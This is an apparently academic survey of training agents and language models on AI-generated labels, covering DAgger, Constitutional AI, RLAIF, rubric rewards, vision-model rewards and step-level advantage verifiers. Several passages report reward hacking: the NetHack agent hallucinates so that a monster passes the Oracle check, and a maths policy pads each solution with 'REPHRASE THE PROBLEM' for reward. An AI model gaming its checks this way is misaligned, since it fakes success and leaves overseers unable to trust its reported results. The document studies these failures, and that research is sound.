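Zhong and colleagues' results for DAgger depend on the GPT-4 of 2023. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tests the method with a teacher that is good at the task. The students, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were trained to fix real software bugs, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model specialised in programming as the teacher. At each turn either the student or the teacher acted, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. The teacher's action was used as the label at every turn, including those where the student acted.

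| Share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved (%) | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO, with test results as the reward | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Imitating the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

On-policy distillation also trains the student on situations it reaches by itself, but compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's token by token. The GRPO result isn't quite comparable, because GRPO trained on 293 problems while the other methods had 2,338 available.

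Action labels can work well even when the number of possible actions is practically unlimited, as they did for a programming agent that writes its own commands. The labeller's ability to do the task seems to matter more than the size of the action space. Li and colleagues didn't test verdicts, so their results don't show which kind of label is better when the teacher is strong.

Another objection to DAgger applies however capable the teacher is. The teacher has to name the right action immediately, but *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that many of an agent's actions prove right or wrong only later, when a tool returns its output or the task succeeds or fails. DAgger also adds the teacher's labels to the training data without checking them for mistakes. A model that judges a whole stretch of play afterwards, as GPT-4 did for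 Zhong and colleagues, can at least see what each step led to.

Developers can also ask a model both whether an action was right and what the agent should have done instead. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, review every step that student models took in customer service and online shopping tasks. If a step was right, the student trained to repeat it. If it was wrong, Gemma wrote a corrected action and a one-sentence explanation of the mistake. Averaged over four student models and two environments, the success rate rose from 43% to 51% when the students learned the corrected actions, and to 60% when they also learned to write the explanations. Learning only to explain the mistakes worked better than learning only the corrections in all eight combinations of model and environment.

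The approved steps also mattered. When Zeng and colleagues left them out of one student's training, its success at customer service fell by 7.1 points, probably because it then trained only on what to do after a mistake. Giving them half the weight of the corrections, instead of a tenth, lowered success by nearly as much. With that weighting, the student mostly practised what it already did.

Copying the expert's own attempts can also fail badly. Gemma, the expert, bought the right product in 53% of the shopping tasks, but the three smaller models trained to imitate its attempts succeeded in only 15% to 19%, which was worse than before the training. They had learned to keep searching but not when to stop and buy. Training the smaller models on labels for their own attempts avoided this problem.

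However, Gemma had access to the reference solution or the target product for each task, so its labels were partly oracle labels. When Gemma labelled without this information, the success of three students at customer service was 7.5 points lower on average. It was still 2 to 10 points higher than before training, so Gemma's own judgement also helped.

### Correcting a robot

*RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent both to label a robot policy's training data and to advise the policy while it works. The simulated robot arms in the study have a fault that adds a small fixed error, called a drift, to every motion command. For example, the policy plans the right movement, but the hand ends up too far to the left. A reasoning model, usually Claude Opus 5.5, looks at camera images and a table of commanded and actual movements, then estimates the direction and rough size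 of the drift along each axis.

The agent doesn't choose the robot's actions. Each training label is the policy's own plan minus the agent's estimate of the drift:

corrected plan = policy's plan − estimated drift.

The policy learns to produce this corrected plan when given a short text such as "push right, slightly". A fixed template generates the text from the same drift estimate. In about half of the training examples, the program replaces the estimate with a different drift and changes both the text and the target to match. The policy must then use the text, because the same scene can require different movements. Training never uses the true drift.

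After training, the policy still depends on the agent. The agent makes a new estimate after each of the first three short runs of movement and then after every fourth run, and the template turns the estimate into text for the part of the policy that controls movement. On a standard set of manipulation tasks, success rose from 9% to 87% under a constant drift and from 42% to 84% under a drift drawn at random for each attempt. Without drift, false alarms lowered success from 96% to 89%. When Claude controlled the robot directly, it succeeded only 53% of the time under the constant drift and 58% under the random one, and it took more than twice as long per success. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent at direct control, came close to the combined system, with 78% and 84%.

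Training isn't always necessary. Subtracting the estimated drift from the untrained policy's commands gave 84% and 93%. But writing a program to do this requires knowing the form of the fault and how the robot's commands work.

Zhang and colleagues also paired one policy trained with Claude's labels with ten different agents. The more accurate the agent's estimates, the more often the robot succeeded, with a correlation of 0.96. The policy's training was the same in all ten cases, so this result concerns the advice the policy receives while working and doesn't measure how accurate the training labels have to be. The labels may tolerate a good deal of error. If the agent overestimates a drift during training, the text and the target are wrong by the same amount, so the policy still learns what the text means. Zhang and colleagues also tried the open model Kimi K3 as the agent both in training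 and afterwards, and success was 82% under both kinds of drift. But Kimi K3's estimates were as accurate as Claude's, so it remains unclear how much a worse labeller would have reduced success.

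## How does a model label preferences, and do its labels train as well as human ones?

A summary or a piece of advice has no single step to approve or correct, so labellers usually compare written answers with each other. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to train a chatbot on comparisons made by a model, which they called the "feedback model".

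"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes an attempt to train an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels about harm. The starting model, which had been trained with human feedback only to be helpful, received prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. It criticised its own answers according to a written principle and rewrote them, and a fresh model learned to imitate the rewrites. This new model then wrote two answers to each of 182,831 such prompts, and the feedback model chose the less harmful one according to one of 16 principles, drawn at random for each comparison. Under one principle, the better answer is the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The reward model learned from these AI labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so AI labels replaced only part of the human ones.

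Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained entirely on human labels, at a given level of helpfulness. But the assistants had learned different standards. The older human labels probably rewarded evasive answers, because workers at the time were simply asked to choose the less harmful option. Workers in the final test were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question when both were equally harmless, so some of the advantage may come from the change in instructions. With AI labels, developers can change the standard by rewriting a few sentences instead of collecting new human labels.

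### One comparison, from prompt to gradient

Lee and colleagues used a similar pipeline for summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, the writer adopted two kittens and learned that they had a parasite. Summary A includes the diagnosis, the adoption agency's refusal to pay vet bills and the writer's hope of getting the fee back. Summary B includes only the parasite and the writer's wish to be reimbursed.

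The judge's first prompt defines a good summary in terms of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. It then gives the post, both summaries and an instruction to explain which is better. A second prompt repeats all this, adds the judge's explanation, and ends with "Preferred Summary=". The program takes the probabilities that the judge's next token is "1" or "2" and rescales them to add up to 1.

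Suppose the judge gives summary A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first. The program then swaps the order of the summaries, and A gets 0.60. The average, 0.70, becomes the label. This is a *soft label*, while a *hard label* would record only that A was preferred.

Swapping the order of the two summaries matters because judges often favour one position. PaLM 2 L, the largest judge that Lee and colleagues used, chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, usually the first. The smallest, PaLM 2 XS, did so for 56% of pairs, nearly always choosing the second. If a judge's choice depends only on position, averaging the two orders gives 0.5, so the label favours neither summary.

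Next, the reward model gives each summary a score. Let d be A's score minus B's. As in RLHF with human labels, the reward model's probability that A is better is σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. If the soft label is p, the loss for this pair is

L = −[p log σ(d) + (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))].

The derivative of L with respect to d is σ(d) − p. If the reward model starts by scoring B higher, with d = −0.3, then σ(d) is 0.43 and the derivative is −0.27. Training therefore raises A's score and lowers B's. Training on this pair alone would stop changing the scores when σ(d) reached 0.70, at d = log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. With a hard label, p is 1 and the loss keeps falling as d increases.

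This may explain why Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones. When their feedback model reasoned before answering, it usually committed to one option, and its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. Limiting them to 40–60% worked best. A 99% label trains toward a score gap of 4.6, and a 60% label toward a gap of only 0.41.

Finally, the policy writes new summaries, and the reward model scores each one after its last token. A second network estimates the score to expect. If a summary scores 1.2 and the estimate was 0.9, its advantage is +0.3, and training raises the probability of every token in it. In symbols, Lee and colleagues minimise

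−Σ log π(token | text so far) × (score − expected score),

and add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The judge plays no part in this step. Its view of the kitten summaries affects the policy only through what the reward model learned.

### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues compared AI and human labels on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They used existing datasets in which people had compared pairs of answers. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM 2 L's labels for the same kind of data. The reward models and the policies were all PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model. People then ranked the policies' outputs, with three raters for each item.

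Training with either AI or human labels made answers longer, which raters may prefer. The average summary grew from 132 characters to 164 with AI labels and 161 with human ones. The figures in brackets are estimated win rates for answers of equal length.

| Share of comparisons won | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the starting policy | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels against the starting policy | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
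| AI labels against human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |
| AI labels from a judge the policy's size, against the starting policy | 68% (59%) | – |
| Direct scoring against the starting policy | 74% (65%) | 66% |
| Direct scoring against labels from a judge the policy's size | 60% (56%) | – |

Human and AI labels did about equally well, although length accounts for more than half of the improvement in summaries. For harmless dialogue, raters judged each answer separately and found 64% of the starting policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% after training with human labels and 88% after training with AI labels.

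The harmlessness result is surprising because the judge agreed with the human labels on only about 72% of the pairs. If every disagreement had been the judge's mistake, its labels would probably not have trained a better policy. Some of the human labels were probably wrong, or reflected a different standard from the one the later raters used.

Agreement with people was also a poor guide to how useful the labels were for training. On summaries, PaLM 2 L agreed with people 78.0% of the time, the medium-sized PaLM 2 S 73.8% and PaLM 2 XS 62.7%. Yet the policy trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels did nearly as well against the starting policy as the one trained on PaLM 2 L's, and the difference was not statistically significant. In another experiment, a more detailed prompt raised PaLM 2 L's agreement only from 76.1% to 78.0%, but people preferred the resulting policy's summaries 59% of the time over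 those of the policy trained using the less detailed prompt. Lee and colleagues trained only one policy with each prompt, so this result may be partly due to chance.

More elaborate prompting didn't always help. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed prompt lowered agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%. Averaging the verdicts from 16 separately sampled explanations also lowered agreement, to between 72.8% and 76.2% depending on how random the sampling was. Lee and colleagues suspect that sampling produced worse explanations.

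In direct scoring, the judge replaces the reward model and gives a probability to every score from 1 to 10. The program takes the weighted average,

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10),

and rescales it to lie between −1 and 1. Using PaLM 2 XS as the judge, this beat the version in which the same model's preferences trained a reward model. On helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the very same model. Its 66% win rate can't come from distilling a stronger model, since the policy learned only from its own earlier judgments.

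Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label would cost $0.06, assuming GPT-4's 2023 prices and that the model processes each pair twice. A human label would cost about $0.67 at a commercial service's rates, not counting the cost of training annotators. Combining human and AI labels to train the reward model didn't improve the resulting policy, which beat the starting policy 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same experiment.

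### Better liked, but less often right

Win rates can hide factual errors. In one of Lee and colleagues' showcase examples, the writer of a post bought a computer for 5,000 kroner and a monitor for about 2,000, but the policy trained on AI labels wrote that the computer cost 7,000.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, measured preference and correctness separately. They trained a 13-billion-parameter chatbot in Chinese and English, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Human checkers went through 500 of its labels in each main category, leaving out ties:

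| Category | Accuracy of plain AI labels | Accuracy of hybrid labels |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Maths | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Others, such as reasoning and summaries | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| All | 58.6% | 68.4% |

The plain labels were little better than chance on maths and multiple-choice questions. The judge tended to favour detailed, well-presented answers whether or not they were correct.

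Evaluators then compared answers to 240 test prompts without knowing which model had written each one. They also judged whether each answer was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful. Halfway through training on plain AI labels, the policy won 58.1% of comparisons with its starting version, but its share of satisfactory answers had fallen from 62.9% to 58.3%. By late in training, the share was 54.6%. For example, when one prompt asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the starting policy gave only the line, while the trained policy quoted a long passage and added an inaccurate account of the poem.

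The hybrid method repairs the labels by using known correct answers:

1. The judge extracts the final result from each response, or compares it with the reference answer, to decide whether the response is correct.
2. A correct response beats an incorrect one, however well the incorrect one reads.
3. If both are correct, the judge compares their reasoning. If both are wrong, the pair gets no preference.

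Li and colleagues applied this only to maths and multiple-choice questions. They also added about 1,000 pairs that ranked a harmless rewrite above a harmful answer. Trained on these labels, the policy still won 56.9% of comparisons with its starting version, and the share of satisfactory answers rose to 65.0%.

These differences are small. On 240 prompts, training with plain AI labels led to 11 fewer satisfactory answers, and training with hybrid labels led to 5 more. Standard tests give stronger evidence. After 360 training steps, the average score on four tests of knowledge, maths and programming fell from 47.3 to 39.4 with plain labels but didn't change with hybrid ones. With longer training, scores fell under both methods.

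Better labels didn't always lead to better answers in the same category. Hybrid labels raised the share of satisfactory answers on multiple choice from 60% to 75%, but the share on maths stayed at 25%, even though the labels had become much more accurate.

The repair also relies on reference answers, which act as oracle labels, so it isn't purely AI feedback. They make the judge's task much easier, since it can compare a result with the right answer instead of working out the answer itself. The repair raised the cost of labelling nine responses to a prompt from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35, while having three people label a single pair cost ¥6.3. These figures exclude the cost of obtaining reference answers, which existing datasets often provide but developers otherwise have to write.

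### What laboratories reported in 2025

All these judges were far weaker than today's models, but several laboratories described similar methods in 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used automatic checks for maths and code, and AI preference labels for general helpfulness. An earlier DeepSeek model compared each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, then trained a reward model on the resulting 66,000 pairs.

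Alibaba still used human preference data in training Qwen3. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), an older Qwen model scored answers against a reference where one was available, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored answers to prompts without one. In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI instead had the model compare its own answers using written criteria. Moonshot kept training this judge on tasks with checkable results, in the hope of improving its judgments on other tasks too.

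Written criteria like these are called rubrics. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every prompt a checklist of its own. For a medical question, the list might include recommending urgent care or not suggesting a dangerous drug. A judge decides whether an answer meets each item, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the items met ÷ total weight of all items.

An answer that meets checklist items weighted 5 and 3 but misses one weighted 2 gets 0.8. GRPO turns these scores into advantages, so the method needs no preference labels or reward model. In another version, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives a single score.

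On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the best rubric method scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's overall rating. The model that wrote the checklists could consult reference answers, so some of the information came from a trusted source, as in *HRLAIF*. A policy can still learn to exploit the judge, even with a checklist.

### Comparing pictures of a robot's work

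With chatbots, researchers can only compare AI labels with human opinions, but in a simulator they can also train an agent on the environment's own reward as a comparison. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this. It gives a judge model two pictures from the agent's attempts and a goal such as "to open the drawer". The judge describes the pictures, then picks the one closer to the goal or marks the pair as undecided. The program discards undecided pairs and trains a reward model on the rest with the Bradley-Terry loss.

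Labelling continues as the agent learns, which keeps the labels relevant to what the agent is currently doing. On the robot-arm tasks, the judge compared 40 random pairs of recent pictures after every 4,000 steps, up to a total of 20,000 pairs. After each update to the reward model, the program recalculated the rewards for all the agent's stored experience.

Wang and colleagues compared these labels with perfectly consistent ones that a program calculated from the simulator's reward. Agents trained on the AI labels did at least as well on six of seven tasks and worse on the seventh, folding a cloth. They did better at sweeping a cube into a hole. Wang and colleagues suspect that the simulator's reward was at fault there, because it also rewards the robot for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary.

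They made judging easier on the robot-arm tasks by hiding the arm in the pictures, moving the camera to show the object clearly and starting the gripper close to it. The judge also made most of its mistakes on pairs that showed similar progress, where choosing the wrong picture matters least.

Asking the same judge for a score between 0 and 1 worked worse on every task. On the drawer task, most of the scores were 0, and the reward model seems to have learned to predict 0 for everything. Lee and colleagues had more success with direct scoring, perhaps partly because they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. This average can differ between two answers even when their most likely score is the same.

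*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge and added four Minecraft tasks. It also tested its own method, which adds a second reward model that compares the current picture with one from 16 steps earlier.

| Task | Label accuracy | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L | Simulator reward at every step | Simulator reward only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
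| Six control and robot tasks | 70–91% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fight a spider | 82% | 53% | 85% | 99% | 84% |
| Milk a cow | 78% | 50% | 95% | 38% | 37% |
| Shear a sheep | 80% | 47% | 70% | 67% | 47% |
| Hunt a cow | 76% | 29% | 52% | 58% | 15% |

The last four columns give success rates for the best version of each agent, averaged over three training runs with five test attempts each. The averages are rough because there are so few runs, and the standard errors for RL-VLM-F in Minecraft range from 22 to 38 percentage points.

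Labels with 70% to 91% accuracy can be good enough on the six easier tasks, but nearly every agent reached 100% on them, so they can't show which method is better. In Minecraft, labels of similar accuracy gave much lower success rates with RL-VLM-F. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which must score every situation on a single scale of progress and whose scores change as the agent reaches new places. Their second reward model only has to classify whether the situation has improved. It worked well for milking cows, while an agent trained on the simulator's hand-written step-by-step reward succeeded only 38% of the time, which shows that a simulator's reward can be a poor training signal.

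The choice of judge model matters a great deal. In Chen and colleagues' test, the open model Gemma 3 12B was 50% to 54% accurate on all ten tasks, where guessing gives 50%. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) found that small judges chose the second picture at least 80% of the time in four robot environments. When the labels were close to random, agents trained with RL-VLM-F did worse than agents rewarded only for finishing the task.

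RL-VLM-F can also fail in harder environments. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that it did well at opening a drawer but almost completely failed in ALFRED, a simulator of household tasks. Asking the judge to rate each attempt, instead of comparing two, worked better on six of seven tasks. Wang and colleagues had found that comparisons worked better than scores, so comparisons aren't always the better label.

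Developers can also have people label only the difficult pairs. *Preference VLM* (2025) trains on the AI labels that seem reliable and sends uncertain pairs to human annotators. This halved the human feedback needed to match earlier methods.

### Comparing messages in NetHack

An AI judge's preferences can sometimes train an agent better than the true reward does, even when the judge doesn't see everything the agent sees. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Motif* using the game NetHack, which displays a short message on about 10% to 20% of its screens. They collected messages from an existing agent's attempts and had Llama 2 70B compare them in pairs. The judge saw only the messages, not the map or the agent's actions.

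In one comparison, Llama preferred a message about a staircase and a helmet to "It's solid stone." Its explanation was partly wrong because it described a staircase leading up as a chance to go deeper. But the preference was sensible, since stairs and equipment are more useful than a wall.

A reward model learned from these choices and gave each message a score r. The agent's reward was

reward = r / N³ if r is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise,

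where N is how often the message has appeared in the current game. The threshold removes the lower half of the scores, which reduces noise from the judge's mistakes. Dividing by N³ stops the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly. Without it, the agent got stuck trying to interact with armour and weapons that its controls didn't let it use.

An agent trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the game score itself. The agent trained on the score rushed down into the dungeon, where new levels bring points but also stronger monsters. The judge's reward favoured fighting, gaining experience and staying alive, which earned more points in the end. It also rewarded useful actions before they led to points. Opening a door earns no points, but the judge preferred the message "The door opens" because doors often lead somewhere new.

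The agents also differed in how often they killed the pet that accompanies the player. Killing it earns points, and the agent trained on the score did so in 99.4% of games. The agent trained on the judge's reward did so in about 33%, though this varied a lot between training runs. Changing the judge's prompt could also change how an agent played. Prompting the judge to prefer collecting gold made the agent collect about twice as much.

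Klissarov and colleagues also combined the judge's reward with rewards for specific tasks. On two tasks that required reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents made substantial progress with the judge's reward and never succeeded without it. The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives deeper in the dungeon. Agents with the combined rewards succeeded about 30% of the time. Earlier agents had made no real progress on this task without human demonstrations.

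But the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mold, eat the corpse and hallucinate. It then stayed near another monster without attacking until the hallucination made that monster look like the Oracle, which the game's automatic check counted as success. The mistake was in the environment's reward, but an agent trained on that reward alone never found the trick, while the judge's reward had taught this agent to survive long enough to use it.

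Klissarov and colleagues then changed the check so that success didn't count while the agent was hallucinating. The agent still completed the task, but less often. Under the original check, rewording the judge's prompt while keeping almost the same meaning produced an agent that went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle.

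## How does a model label progress and advantage?

An advantage label measures how much a step raised or lowered the chance of success. A model can estimate this number by trying to finish the task from the points before and after the step, or by judging from images how far the task has progressed.

### Why one verdict at the end teaches slowly

Suppose a task requires all ten of its steps to be right, and the policy gets each one right half the time. The policy succeeds in about 1 attempt in 1,000. If GRPO samples groups of 64 attempts, about 94% of the groups contain no success, and it learns nothing from them, even though a typical attempt gets five of the ten steps right.

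Even when some attempts succeed, every step gets the same credit as the whole attempt, whether or not it helped. These errors cancel out over many attempts, because good steps turn up more often in successes than in failures. But the longer the task, the more each outcome depends on other steps, and the more attempts the policy needs. With a score for every step, the policy can learn a good first step from an attempt that went wrong at the fifth.

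Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, note that automatically produced step scores had improved on final verdicts by only 1 to 2%. They argue that a step score should measure how much the step changes the likelihood of success, whereas those scores measured the likelihood of success after the step.

### Scoring a step with a prover

Setlur and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems with known answers, treating each line of a solution as a step. A second model, which they call the *prover* and write as μ, tries to finish the policy's partial solutions. The score of a step is

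A^μ = (μ's chance of success after the step) − (μ's chance of success before it).

If μ solves the problem 40% of the time from the first three lines and 55% of the time after the policy adds a fourth, the fourth line scores +0.15. A line that restates the question leaves the chance of solving the problem at 40% and scores 0. An arithmetic slip that cuts the chance to 10% scores −0.30.

The scores come from sampling, followed by training:

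1. A model writes complete solutions to many problems.
2. A program cuts each solution after every line, and a model finishes it 20 times from each cut. The share of correct final answers estimates the chance of success at that point.
3. Another language model learns to predict this chance from the unfinished solution. Setlur and colleagues used more than 300,000 examples for each policy.
4. During the policy's training, this model scores the solution before and after each step, and the program subtracts.

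Setlur and colleagues call the result a *process advantage verifier*. The third step matters because the raw estimates are noisy. With 20 completions from each point, the standard error on the difference between 0.40 and 0.55 is about 0.16, slightly more than the difference itself. Learning from many examples averages out much of this noise. When they could sample only a little, covering more solutions worked better, but with more sampling it was better to run more completions for each solution.

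The verifier adds to the final verdict and doesn't replace it. The reward for a step is

Q^π + α × A^μ,

where Q^π is the policy's own chance of success after the step, estimated from its final answers, and α sets the weight of the step score. In the reinforcement learning experiments α was 3 or 5, and most values from 0.5 to 6 gave some improvement.

This procedure requires the correct answer to every training problem, to check which completions succeeded, but it doesn't require a human to judge any step. It uses these oracle labels for final answers to produce labels for individual steps.

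Setlur and colleagues also tried adding μ's chance of success to the reward, instead of the change in that chance. The policy learned to begin every solution with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", and it kept doing this for the rest of training. The line contributed nothing, but it received a high reward because a strong prover could solve most problems from there. The two rewards are equivalent in theory, since subtracting the starting chance affects all next steps equally, but the policy tries only a few of those steps. The subtraction then keeps it from being rewarded for a position that was already good.

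### A prover can be too weak or too strong

The policy can't usefully act as its own prover, because standard algorithms already estimate its advantages from the final verdicts, and adding them again gives the training no new direction. A very weak prover nearly always fails, whether it starts before or after a given step, and a very strong one nearly always succeeds, so with either one almost every step scores close to zero.

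One simple way to make a stronger prover is to let the policy try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. If the policy succeeds in one try with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. The table applies this formula to a good step on a hard problem and a good step on an easier one.

| Policy's chance before and after the step | Score with K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
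|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 → 0.04 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.25 |
| 0.40 → 0.55 | +0.15 | +0.16 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

On the hard problem, a stronger prover makes the good step easier to identify, but on the easier one, 32 tries nearly always succeed with or without that step. In experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, K = 4 tries worked better than 2 or 32.

A prover can be weaker than the policy it helps. When Setlur and colleagues used step scores to guide a search for solutions, a 27-billion-parameter model gained more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from one its own size. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for policies of both 2 and 9 billion parameters. The policies overtook it soon after training began, so distillation from a stronger model can't explain their improvement.

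The gains were much larger than the earlier 1 to 2%. Search guided by step scores was over 8% more accurate than picking the best of many complete solutions with a model that predicts final correctness, and it used between a fifth and two thirds of the computation. In reinforcement learning, the step scores raised accuracy by about 7 points over final verdicts alone, and the policies reached a given accuracy with roughly a sixth of the training. These policies also kept a wider variety of approaches. With 64 or more tries per problem, the policy trained on final verdicts alone solved fewer problems than the model had before reinforcement learning.

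These experiments used small models from 2024 and kept each prover fixed. Setlur and colleagues left open how to choose a good prover for a policy that keeps improving.

### What makes an advantage label accurate?

An advantage label can be far too high or too low and still be useful. Suppose a small training update raises or lowers each action's probability according to its label. If L(a) is the label of action a, L̄ is the policy's average label in that situation and η is the size of the update, the new probability is about

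π(a) × [1 + η(L(a) − L̄)].

Multiplying each change in probability by the action's true advantage A(a), and adding up, gives the change in the chance of success:

gain ≈ η Σ π(a) (L(a) − L̄) A(a) = η × Cov(L, A).

The labels improve the policy if they correlate positively with its true advantage, because the covariance is then positive too. The correlation weights each action by how often the policy takes it. Adding the same amount to every label changes nothing, and doubling every label only makes the update larger.

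The kitchen agent with the unwashed slice goes to the sink 60% of the time, to the fridge 30% and to the stove 10%, with true advantages of +0.15, −0.15 and −0.45. Here is how four imaginary labellers that answer only +1 or −1 would affect it:

| Labeller | Sink | Fridge | Stove | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves only the sink | +1 | −1 | −1 | +0.18 | +0.91 |
| Also approves the stove | +1 | −1 | +1 | +0.09 | +0.49 |
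| Rejects only the stove | +1 | +1 | −1 | +0.09 | +0.75 |
| Approves only the fridge | −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.09 | −0.49 |

The first three labellers improve the agent, though two of them make a mistake. The fourth is right about the stove but makes the agent worse, because it is wrong about the two actions the agent takes most. The labeller that rejects only the stove is useful until the agent stops going to the stove. After that, every action the agent takes gets the same label, so the learning stops.

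The covariance is also the correlation multiplied by the spread of the labels and the spread of the true advantages. This explains the results with provers. A prover that is too weak or too strong gives labels with almost no spread. A prover that prefers the wrong steps gives a negative correlation. The final verdict provides some protection, because with both rewards the gain becomes

η × [Var(A^π) + α × Cov(A^μ, A^π)],

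where A^π is the policy's own advantage. The first term is never negative, so it can outweigh a slightly misleading prover.

Setlur and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that a larger spread in the prover's scores guarantees more improvement as long as the scores don't conflict too badly with the policy's own advantages. But the published proof reverses a sign at one step, and the theorem can't hold in general. For example, if no step in any situation changes the policy's chance of success, a small update can't improve the policy, however much the prover's scores vary. A good prover might still help such a policy later, by steering it towards positions where it can begin to succeed.

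### Taking differences of an unreliable score

Many tasks have no prover that can finish them from any point, so researchers train a model to score situations and use the change in score to label progress. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Navigating Noisy Feedback* that using the change in score also limits the harm from a language model's uncertain answers.

They described two consecutive situations to a language model and asked whether the move from one to the other was good. A small scoring model σ then learned from the answers with the Bradley-Terry loss. The usual method, as in RL-VLM-F, rewards the agent with the score of the situation it is in. Lin and colleagues rewarded the change:

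reward = σ(situation now) − σ(situation before).

Asking the language model the same question repeatedly has the same effect as using a soft label. If the model approves a move in 90% of its answers, training pushes the scores before and after the move 2.2 apart. At 50% the gap is zero, so less consistent answers produce smaller rewards. The rewards along a path add up to the last score minus the first, so the agent can't collect more by walking back and forth.

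In three grid worlds, the agent had to reach a goal behind zero, one or two locked doors. The table shows the share of 1,000 pairs that each language model ranked correctly, followed by the share that the scoring model ranked correctly after it was trained on that language model's answers.

| Language model | No locked door | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69% → 77% | 54% → 55% | 58% → 66% |
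| Mixtral | 76% → 89% | 65% → 74% | 60% → 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93% → 98% | 89% → 97% | 90% → 96% |
| GPT-4 | 100% → 100% | 98% → 98% | 99% → 99% |

The scoring model was usually more accurate than the labels it learned from, because it had to fit many of them with one consistent set of scores. With one answer per pair, agents learned well from GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, but in the worlds with locked doors they failed to learn from either weaker model.

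Lin and colleagues then made artificial labels with a known error rate for the world with two locked doors. An agent trained with ten labels per pair became almost optimal, even though each label was right only 60% of the time. A majority vote of ten such labels is right only about 73% of the time, so the rest of the improvement must have come from combining information across pairs. Mixtral's real answers also worked better with five per pair than with one.

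But the artificial errors were random. If a language model always makes the same mistake, the scoring model learns it with full confidence. This may have happened in a simulation of a hopping robot. The prompt asked for comparisons of the robot's speed, and the weaker language models' labels favored higher speeds, although the robot only needed to keep moving forward without falling. In that simulation, rewarding the score directly worked better than rewarding the change in score.

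### Scoring a robot's progress from images

A frame's position in a video of a successful task is a rough progress label, because later frames usually show more progress. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used these labels to train Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, on videos from 24 sources. A frame 30% of the way through a video was labeled 0.3, so nobody had to label frames by hand.

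The resulting scores were inaccurate, but they correlated with progress. They matched the label, which had eleven possible values, only 14% of the time and were off by 0.30 on average. Always answering 0.5 would have given a smaller average error, 0.27, if the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven values, but a robot could learn nothing from a constant score. Within single attempts in a simulator, the model's scores had an average correlation of 0.58 to 0.67 with the simulator's own measure of progress.

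Using these scores as the reward in reinforcement learning raised a robot policy's success rate from 55.6% to 58.9%, compared with 60.7% for the simulator's true reward. Wu and colleagues trained only one policy with each reward, and success rates varied by 2 to 3 points between evaluation runs, so the improvement is only slightly larger than the noise. They also trained a version of the model that compares the current image with an earlier one and outputs +1 or −1. It identified the direction of change correctly 85% of the time, but using its output as the reward raised the success rate only to 56.6%.

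Qing, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *PF-RL*, turn progress into an advantage explicitly. Their model places the current image and an image of the goal in an abstract space where the distance between them approximates the number of moves left. Each move is a short burst of actions. Its advantage is

advantage = (moves left before) − (moves left after) − 1.

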